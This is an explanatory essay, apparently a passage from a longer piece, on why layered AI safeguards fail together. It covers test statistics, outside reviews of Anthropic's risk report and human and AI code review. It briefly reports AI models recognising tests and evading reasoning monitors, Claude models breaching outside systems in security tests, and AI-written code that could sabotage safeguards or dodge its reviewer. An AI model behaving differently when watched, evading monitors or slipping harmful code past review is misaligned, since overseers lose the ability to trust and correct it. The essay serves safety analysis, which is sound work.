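| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
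| Lessons from training carry over in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Iterated amplification has question marks because the paper is inconsistent about it. The table counts it as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

The three cheap techniques share five failure conditions. Adding AI feedback to human feedback protects against none of the five and adds the risk of collusion. The techniques that are easiest to combine therefore share the most failure conditions, which is a problem for a developer with a small safety budget. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay the added cost of using them. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition in the table causes both to fail.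 It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than measurement, and they call the analysis exploratory. A "yes" could mean a large or small risk, so the table does not give a value for β. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch some of what the training techniques miss. But the basic point does not depend on precise numbers. When ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the same way as the others.

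Geoffrey Irving took a similar view in 2026. He is chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said developers won't get "a lot of nines with the current technology". He thinks monitoring, training for honesty and tools that look inside a model could all fail for the same underlying reason.

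Irving thinks the failures become correlated as developers try to fix them. When developers see a model misbehave, they train the behaviour out, but their methods reach only part of the problem. The remaining failures tend to be alike because they are the ones those methods can't reach. The same thing happened with the two checks, where half of the original requests were disguised but 90% of those that got past the first check were. Irving's explanation is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and he declined to put a probability on disaster. He is fairly optimistic that there is a way to make AI systems reliably honest and safe, though people may not find it in time.

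### When an adversary looks for the gap

The difficulty models treat dangerous cases as random draws from a fixed mix, but an attacker chooses which ones to send. The two checks let through 41% of requests when half are disguised, and will let through 81% once attackers notice that disguise works and stop sending plain requests. An attacker who finds a request that gets past every safeguard can also reuse it. So a company that measures how often its safeguards fail together on random cases will probably underestimate how often they fail together under attack.

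Skilled attackers find such gaps. According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview, the institute's red team has never failed to get around a model's safeguards, though this is getting harder.

That growing difficulty helps, because attackers have limited time and skill too. Someone who varies a request at random needs about 1,000 tries on average to get one past a 99.9% filter. If the company adds a similar check that catches 10% of the filter's misses, the attacker needs about 1,100. If it adds a check that works on a different principle and catches 90% of them, the attacker needs 10,000, and every extra try is another chance for the company to notice and close the account. Rewording a request also doesn't help against a check that doesn't depend on wording, such as giving some models only to people the developer has vetted, which Irving lists as one of the main defences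 against misuse.

Attackers need less extra effort if they can work on one safeguard at a time, and once somebody publishes a method that works, everyone else needs almost none. Developers therefore have to keep repairing the gaps that people find. Irving says that the institute tells them about flaws before it releases any information, and that the repairs often help somewhat. He says the usual plan for misuse is to delay it with safeguards on models while the rest of the world improves its computer security and prepares for pandemics.

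## How well a high reliability can be known

A company that has spent 25 weeks raising its filter's catch rate from 99.9% to 99.95% can test whether the work succeeded by sending the new filter dangerous requests and counting the misses. Misses are so rare at these rates that the test needs tens of thousands of requests, while a hundred are enough for a fair estimate of the catch rate of a filter that stops 50%.

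### How many tests it takes

Suppose the filter catches every request in *n* tests. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a filter with a miss rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of surviving *n* independent tests without a miss. Statisticians usually ask which miss rates would make such a clean run unlikely, meaning less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a rule of thumb for the 95% upper bound:

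highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, and 0.05% takes about 6,000.

A filter that only just meets its rating will probably miss at least once in the 6,000 tests. If its true miss rate is exactly 0.05%, it has a 5% chance of completing them without a miss. For a 95% chance, its miss rate would have to be below 0.0009%, nearly 60 times lower than the rate the company is trying to show.

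Showing that the new filter beats the old one takes even more. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% "power"), at the usual 5% significance level. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about this many tests:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the old filter misses 0.1% of requests and the new one misses 0.05%, the company would need roughly 47,000 tests of each to tell them apart. The old filter would miss about 47 requests in those tests and the new one about 24. With only 3,000 tests of each, the company would expect three misses from the old filter and one or two from the new one, and the new filter would have about a one-in-six chance of missing more than the old one.

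Comparing an old filter with a new one takes fewer requests if both receive the same requests, because only those on which they disagree show a difference. If the new filter fixes half of the old one's misses and adds no new misses, about 16,000 shared requests are enough to detect the improvement.

For a check that catches 50% of dangerous requests, 100 tests measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which is plenty for deciding whether to install it on an unguarded hazard. Measuring a check that will sit behind the 99.9% filter is harder, because the company needs its catch rate on the requests the filter misses. Collecting 100 of those takes about 100,000 dangerous requests, unless a red team can find them faster. Anthropic's testers, for instance, refused six of the 116 commands that got past Claude Code's classifier, so their true catch rate on such commands was probably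 between 2% and 11%, a wide range but one that rules out 50%.

### The case against testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced a much harder version of this problem. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to confirm a similar level of reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers would wait over a million years on average for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

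They looked at two ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is N-version programming, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that testers can't confirm this assumption at such low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably turn up no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 1,000.

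Butler and Finelli saw two remaining options and liked neither. Engineers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or they could stop trying to establish reliability by experiment and choose their methods on other grounds.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after seeing a program run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion and the program runs for *t* hours, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to a billion more. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed the program was that reliable before the test.

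A good track record doesn't justify a belief that strong. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all *n* of its previous uses. If we again start with no opinion about the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault. Testers would have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure before trusting it even as much as the old one. Likewise, once the company retrains the filter, the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one.

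Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to use separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend simple designs and small changes to systems with a long record.

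A miss rate of 0.05% per request is far less demanding than one failure per billion hours, and a developer with enough computing power can run 47,000 tests. Testing becomes difficult again when an attacker needs only one success. If a filter faces 100,000 independent attempts a year and the company wants a 90% chance that none succeeds, the miss rate has to be about one in a million. Confirming that rate takes about 2.8 million tests with no misses.

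Computers have also become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 20-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They say the remaining doubt is whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted. For an AI filter, the judge is often another model. If it wrongly marks one blocked request in 1,000 as a miss, a 99.95% reliable filter will appear to be 99.85% reliable, and running more tests won't correct the error.

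They also complain that people cite them as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. If they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence in a claim. By that standard, a claim of "99.95% reliable" is incomplete unless the company also states how confident it is and why.

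### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

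Serious flaws are probably at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a study that sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

Physicists assessing the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk they calculated.

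The argument had a gap, because it counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety when people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The experts who relied on the analysis missed this, and the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion, so the mistake had not hidden a large danger.

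When a risk estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument behind it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The risk if the argument fails is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is, and anybody can make a risk look alarming by picking a large number. The formula is therefore better for seeing which unknowns matter than for producing an estimate.

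Now suppose the company believes from its tests that its filter is 99.9% reliable. There is a 1% chance that the reasoning from tests to real use is wrong, in which case the true miss rate is 50%. Both figures are invented. The expected miss rate is:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.599%

If the upgrade to 99.95% helps only when the reasoning is right, the expected miss rate falls to:

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.550%

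So the upgrade, which was supposed to halve the risk, removes about 8% of it. A 50% check that really is independent halves whatever gets through in either case, and brings the total to about 0.3%. On paper the two options were worth the same, and now the check removes six times as much. How far apart they are depends on the chance that the reasoning is wrong:

| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | Expected miss rate before | After the upgrade | Share of the risk removed by the upgrade |
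|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.050% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.105% | 0.055% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.150% | 0.100% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.599% | 0.550% | 8% |
| 10% | 5.090% | 5.045% | 1% |

The check is no longer better than the upgrade if there is a shared failure, where whatever misled the company about the filter also makes the check fail. If the check catches half of the filter's misses when the company's reasoning is right and none when it is wrong, it removes exactly as much risk as the upgrade.

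The company's third option is to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. If fixing them halves its chance of being wrong, from 1% to 0.5%, the expected miss rate falls to 0.35% without any change to the filter. That reduction is about five times as large as the upgrade's. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, and setting up a red team to argue that the risk is real.

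### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

AI companies now publish long safety arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company's safety framework requires, includes a section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The section's argument rests on eight main claims and uses ratings such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", where an aircraft engineer would want numbers. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

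In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

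The review is evidence that a weak argument can have a correct conclusion, but it doesn't measure any safeguard's catch rate. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reason the reviewers found most convincing will also weaken as models become more capable, so more will depend on the safeguards.

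METR had much more access for its November review of another section, which covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't easily check who is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis, which Ord and colleagues consider the most effective way to remove errors.

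### Models that recognise tests

One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Unlike a bridge, a model might behave differently when it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it thinks are real and never when it thinks it is being tested. It recognises 90% of tests and always recognises real use. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.1% of tests and conclude that it is 99.9% reliable, but in real use it is only 99% reliable. If the next model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the testers will measure 99.95%. With 47,000 tests of each model, they would probably find a statistically significant improvement, even though reliability in real use is still 99%.

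OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document from November 2026, suggests that this problem is growing. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). This makes good test results harder to interpret, but it doesn't establish that the model behaves worse in real use, since a model can recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. To find out, testers would have to compare its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested with its behaviour when it doesn't.

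A model that believes it is in a test can also do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it a real connection.

Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how a large sample can mislead. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the first search had overlooked. This set contained a fourth incident, which could not have been found by scanning the original 141,000 more carefully. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts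 and found no other case as serious.

### A 50% figure can be wrong too

The ratings of weak checks can also mislead companies. A hundred tests can show that a check's reliability is within ten points of 50%, but only for requests like the ones tested. The check in the earlier example is good at catching plainly worded requests but not disguised ones. It scores about 50% on an even mix but about 90% on plain requests alone, which are the easiest to write. If real attackers disguise every request, it catches 10%, and testing it on 100,000 plain requests would only make the company more certain of the 90% figure.

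Overrating a strong filter is the more dangerous mistake if the company relies on that filter alone. If a filter rated at 99.9% really catches 50%, 500 times as much harm gets through as the company expects. A check rated at 50% that catches nothing lets through twice as much as expected, though it then provides no benefit. Even a check that catches 10% of what the 99.9% filter misses removes less harm than a successful upgrade, so a company that chose the check because it was cheaper may have chosen the worse option.

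With little extra effort, the company can get a much better estimate of what the check would add if it takes its 100 test cases from real incidents and from requests that its red team has already got past the filter.

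## What each further code review catches

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes live. Developers usually submit the change as a pull request, a set of edits that others can comment on, approve or reject. The reviewer may notice an ordinary bug, such as a date calculation that fails in leap years, or a security hole that would let an outsider in. Review can also stop sabotage, because a person or AI model trying to add harmful code has to get it past the reviewer.

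The code under review at an AI company includes its safeguards, so one wrong line could disconnect a monitor or give a sandboxed agent internet access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They worry that AI-written code will introduce severe bugs and vulnerabilities, "whether accidentally or intentionally".

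If one code review is useful, a second should catch some of the problems the first missed, and a third some of those that remain. How soon further reviews stop being worth the time depends on why reviewers miss problems.

### Two models of repeated review

Suppose a batch of code contains 100 defects and each reviewer independently finds 60% of those that remain. The first finds 60, the second 24, the third 9.6 and the fourth 3.8. For *N* defects and a catch rate of *c*:

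defects found by review *n* = *N* × *c* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹

Every review takes the same time but finds 40% as many defects as the one before, so the time spent per defect rises 2.5-fold with each review. If a review lasts six hours, that is six minutes per defect in the first review and about 94 minutes in the fourth. The rise is steeper with better reviewers. If they each catch 90% of the remaining defects, the time per defect goes up tenfold, because each reviewer leaves only a tenth of the defects for the next.

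The number of reviews worth doing depends on how much extra work a missed defect causes later. If each one causes an hour of work, the third review saves 9.6 hours and is worth the six it takes, but the fourth saves only 3.8. If each one causes 100 hours of work, the company should do eight reviews, which is only five more.

This simple model assumes that a defect three people have missed is as easy to find as any other. More realistically, some defects are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they involve a file nobody opens. Suppose that 20 of the 100 defects are invisible and each reviewer finds 75% of the rest.

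| Review | Found, simple model | Left | Found, with 20 invisible defects | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20.1 |

The first review finds 60 defects under either model, so the company can't tell from its result which model is right. After five reviews, one defect remains under the simple model, while 20 remain under the realistic one, and no number of similar reviews will find those 20.

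After two reviews in the realistic model, 25 defects remain, and a third reviewer would find about four of them. A different kind of check, such as running the program on test cases, would find about 12 if it caught half of all defects, including half of those invisible to reviewers. Used first, that check would have found 50 defects, compared with a reviewer's 60, so a company that ranked its checks by how well they do alone would wrongly choose another reviewer for the third check. But if the different check also misses every defect that is invisible to reviewers, it would find only two or three, slightly fewer than another reviewer would.

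Comparing two reviewers' lists doesn't reveal the blind spot either. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of defects. In the realistic model, two reviewers each find 60 defects and have 45 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80. That equals the number of visible defects, so the estimate misses the other 20.

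### Studies of human reviewers

In the 1970s, code review was a formal meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the inspections IBM used. A good team size was four: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. They studied the material alone and then went through it together, in sessions of at most two hours because people found fewer errors after that. For systems software, one inspection took about 90 to 100 person-hours.

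At the insurer Aetna, teams of three to five inspected the design and then the code of a 4,439-statement program and found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers then found another eight per thousand by testing. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. In a case from systems programming, inspections caught about two-thirds.

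Each figure combines a design inspection with a code inspection, so either one alone caught less. The figures are also shares of the errors eventually found. A security hole that nobody discovers for six months doesn't count as a miss, although it may be the most dangerous defect in the program. Fagan, who was recommending the method, cautioned that IBM's results would not represent every situation.

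Fagan's rule was to repeat the whole inspection if the author had to rework more than 5% of the material, since repairs can introduce new errors. Fagan also reasoned that if a team that catches half of all errors finds ten in a module, about ten more remain. A long list of errors is therefore a reason to look again, even though it may feel like a sign that the reviewers have done their job.

Two decades later, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) found in *A Review of Software Inspections* that everyone agreed inspections were effective, but it was unclear whether they were worth the cost. The three were already helping to run an experiment on a live project, described in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). A team at Lucent Technologies was writing a compiler for software that runs telephone switches. Over 18 months the researchers followed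 88 inspections, randomly assigning each piece of code to one, two or four reviewers, drawn mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went through a second session with different reviewers.

Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two sessions with two reviewers each did no better than one session with four. In a few inspections, the code's author had to fix the defects the first pair found before the second pair began. The researchers dropped this requirement because it doubled the typical wait from 10 working days to 20 without reliably increasing the number of defects found.

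This resembles the model with invisible defects, in which two good reviewers find nearly everything that reviewers can see, but the reviewers at Lucent overlapped far less. Their median overlap was zero, whereas in the model 45 of the 75 defects that a pair finds would be on both reviewers' lists. Reviewers who almost never find the same defect are probably each finding a small share of the total. If each independently found 10%, a pair would find 19% and a team of four 34%.

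The larger teams should therefore have done better, but they seem to have lost their advantage. One explanation the researchers considered was the meeting where reviewers pooled their findings. Teams of four rejected more of the issues their members had reported, possibly including real defects. The result is therefore good evidence against putting four people in a meeting, but weaker evidence that two reviewers leave few defects for others to find.

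The evidence is even weaker for severe defects. A typical inspection found three or four true defects, and the whole experiment found roughly 300. If one in 100 was severe (an invented share), the experiment found about three severe defects, far too few to compare team sizes. The researchers didn't measure severity, and they point out that a method that finds fewer but worse defects may be better.

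Review has since become much lighter. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of about nine million changes at Google and compared them with the earlier findings of Rigby and Bird (2013). Most of the projects Rigby and Bird studied, which included Microsoft, AMD and open-source projects, had settled on two reviewers, even when developers invited more. Additional reviewers added few comments, and Rigby and Bird concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects.

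The number of comments is a rough measure of what each further review catches, since one comment may correct a variable's name and another may prevent a leak of every customer's data. Programmers may also ask more people to review changes that are risky or hard to follow, which would make it difficult to isolate the effect of an extra reviewer. At Google, changes with more reviewers got more comments, but the median change had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter had more than one.

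Google's changes were small, with a median of 24 lines, and half of the reviews were over within four hours. The researchers also surveyed 44 developers about a change they had recently submitted. All 44 considered review at Google valuable in general, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug. The employee who introduced code review at the company had mainly wanted developers to write code that others could understand. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected.

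Nobody knows how many of the 44 changes had bugs, so two out of 44 is not a catch rate. It may not be a poor result either, because Google's developers were making about 20,000 changes a day, and if one review in 22 found a bug, reviewers would find about 900 bugs a day. Forty-four answers are too few to make that estimate reliable, and we can learn almost nothing from them about rare disasters. The researchers also didn't interview developers who work with specialist reviewers, such as security experts, who are presumably the most likely to catch a dangerous flaw.

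None of these studies tested reviewers against sabotage. Some accidental defects fall where reviewers look, but a saboteur who knows the reviewers' habits will choose one of the 20 places they never check. A reviewer who catches 60% of accidental defects might therefore catch almost none of the saboteur's.

### AI reviewers

OpenAI's automated reviewer, a version of the company's coding agent Codex, reads every pull request inside the company. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that it comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code that people wrote.

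Neither percentage measures the share of defects that review catches, because an author may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one, and a pull request without comments may still contain a defect. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments as wrong and realising only after an hour's work that Codex had been right.

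OpenAI measured how often the AI reviewer found defects that people had already confirmed. Even with limited computing power, it found many of the serious ones, though it did consistently better on code written by people than on code written by Codex. But the confirmed defects came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so the test left out any defects that both versions miss.

The company deliberately gave up some of the reviewer's catch rate to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore or bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise:

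P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes, and catching a real bug saves two hours. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save 1,000 hours, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. A reviewer tuned for everyday code will therefore suppress many warnings that would be worth reading on a critical system. OpenAI lets teams adjust this balance with written instructions for each part of their code.

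Running the same AI reviewer again costs little, so the rising cost per defect matters less than it does with people. But someone still has to read the comments. Suppose that in the example with 20 invisible defects, each run also raises ten new false alarms. On the first run, 60 of the 70 comments are right, but by the fourth only about one in 12 is.

Giving the reviewer more information is often better than running it again. Earlier tools were usually given only the changed lines, so they often missed problems in how a change affected the rest of the program. When OpenAI let its reviewer open the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The reviewer could now detect some of the defects that had been invisible in the model's terms.

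Because Codex both writes and reviews code, OpenAI has to watch for failures shared by writer and reviewer, and for the model learning to write code that avoids its own objections. The company says it has no clean way to measure this. It compares how often the reviewer finds real problems in code by Codex and in code by people, and considers the rates, 46% and 53%, similar enough to suggest that oversight is not weakening much. The gap is hard to interpret because Codex may make different mistakes from people.

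Over-reliance on the AI reviewer may be a more immediate problem. Trębacz said in the talk that developers were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe, although the company's measurements did not yet show a large effect. If human reviewers check less carefully because of the AI reviewer, they can cancel its benefit. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, which suggests this hasn't happened there, but it published no figures for the decline.

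Studies from outside the company are less favourable to AI reviewers. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from AI coding agents on GitHub. Their main comparison covered the 2,456 on which reviewers had left comments but no formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI or other automated reviewers | 281 | 45% | 35% |
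| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% |

The paper concludes that automated reviewers should not replace people. That may be good advice, but the merge rates are poor evidence for it. A reviewer that stopped more bad changes would also have a lower merge rate, and people may spend their time on pull requests that already look promising, which would raise theirs.

Chowdhury and Ferdous also searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained any of these words. They think the noise from the other comments is a cause of abandonment, but they didn't do the same count for merged pull requests, so it's unclear whether those had less noise. The human inspectors at Lucent also produced a lot of noise, as only 13% of the issues they wrote down before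 their meetings turned out to be true defects.

Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier analysis with more worrying results for AI reviewers. Developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. OpenAI's 53% is far above that range. A better model, access to the whole codebase and holding back doubtful comments may all have contributed, but OpenAI was also reporting on its own product.

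Human and AI reviewers also look for different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares them across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked what the code did, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Code grew more in length and complexity when developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestions than when they adopted a person's. This is a correlation, but if the suggestions caused the extra growth, AI review makes the next review harder.

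Most of these figures are already somewhat dated. OpenAI's come from late 2025, and Chowdhury and Ferdous studied pull requests from a collection made that year. Reviewers running on current models probably catch more. But the same models also write the code, so a higher catch rate doesn't by itself mean that fewer defects get through.

### When AI writes most of the code

AI has made code much faster to write, but people can't read it much faster than before. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, and human developers review the result. In Google's 2018 case study, developers averaged 3.2 hours of review a week. If AI tripled the number of changes and each took as long to review as before, they would need 9.6 hours a week. If they kept to 3.2 hours,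 each change would get a third of the review time.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If those changes took as much human time as before, letting AI handle the other 12% alone would free enough time for only about 14% more changes. The real gain could be much larger, since AI presumably also saves time on the changes that still involve people.

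The 88% doesn't measure how much code people review. An engineer can steer a change by describing what it should do, without reading the resulting code. Engineers may also read every line of a change that needed no steering. To judge safety, the company would also want to know how many changes someone understood before they went live.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of coding agents' pull requests in open-source projects get no recorded human review. It also cites a study that used tools that scan code without running it to find problems agents had introduced. The latest version of the software still contained 22.7% of those problems. Open-source projects range from hobbies to critical infrastructure, so these figures may not apply to an AI company.

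When coverage is that low, a second review is rarely the best use of a reviewer's time. If human reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the changes they read, but read only 38.6% of changes, they catch about 23% of all defects, assuming defects are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes. Under the simple model, an hour spent on unreviewed changes finds 2.5 times as many defects as an hour spent on changes that one person has already reviewed.

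AI-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a comparison of 278,790 conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. That increase matters much less than a doubling or tripling of the number of changes.

AI reviewers can relieve part of this bottleneck. Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding a fault in a proposed change usually takes far less computing than writing a correct one, so a company with enough computing to generate the code also has enough to check it. The defects that AI reviewers can't detect will then make up a growing share of what gets through, and finding them takes people or some other kind of check.

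### Is further review wasted?

A third review of routine code is often not worth its cost if similar reviewers have already read the code twice. Suppose that 1,000 routine changes contain 100 defects, that reviewers can't detect 20 of them, and that each pass finds three quarters of the detectable defects that remain. If each review of a change costs $50, one pass over all the changes costs $50,000. The first pass then costs about $830 per defect found, the second $3,300 and the third $13,300. If a defect that gets through costs $5,000 to fix, the first two passes are worth paying for and the third is not.

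Now suppose that a change to the code that keeps AI agents off the internet also has a 10% chance of containing a defect, and that 20% of defects are again invisible, but that a defect here would cause $10 million of harm. A third review has a 0.375% chance of finding a defect that the first two missed, so it is worth $37,500. It still costs about $50, or perhaps several hundred dollars if the reviewer is especially careful. At $50 each, even the seventh review would be worth having.

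But adding a different kind of check is a better option for this change than repeating the review. After seven reviews, the invisible defects still account for $200,000 of expected harm, the same as at the start. A different check that caught half of all defects would be worth $125,000 if it came third, more than three times as much as another review. The company should add that check first and then consider more reviews.

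The weakest assumption is that reviewers catch severe defects as often as ordinary ones, since none of the studies of human review measured this. Severe defects may be harder to see, because the obvious ones tend to break something during testing. If 80% of them were invisible to reviewers, the third review of the critical change would be worth about $9,400 instead of $37,500. That is still far more than the review costs, but the different check would be worth over $400,000.

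The company also has to know which changes are critical. A harmless-looking edit to a shared library can disable a monitor in another part of the system, and a saboteur would try to make a harmful change look routine. If the company never looks more closely at changes that seem routine, it won't learn how often they are critical.

A company could find out what each further code review catches by planting known defects in a sample of routine changes and removing them before the code goes live. Anthropic did something similar when it planted dangerous commands in its testers' sessions. Defects that one reviewer misses and the next one finds are a reason to add reviewers, but if every reviewer misses the same ones, the company needs a different kind of check.

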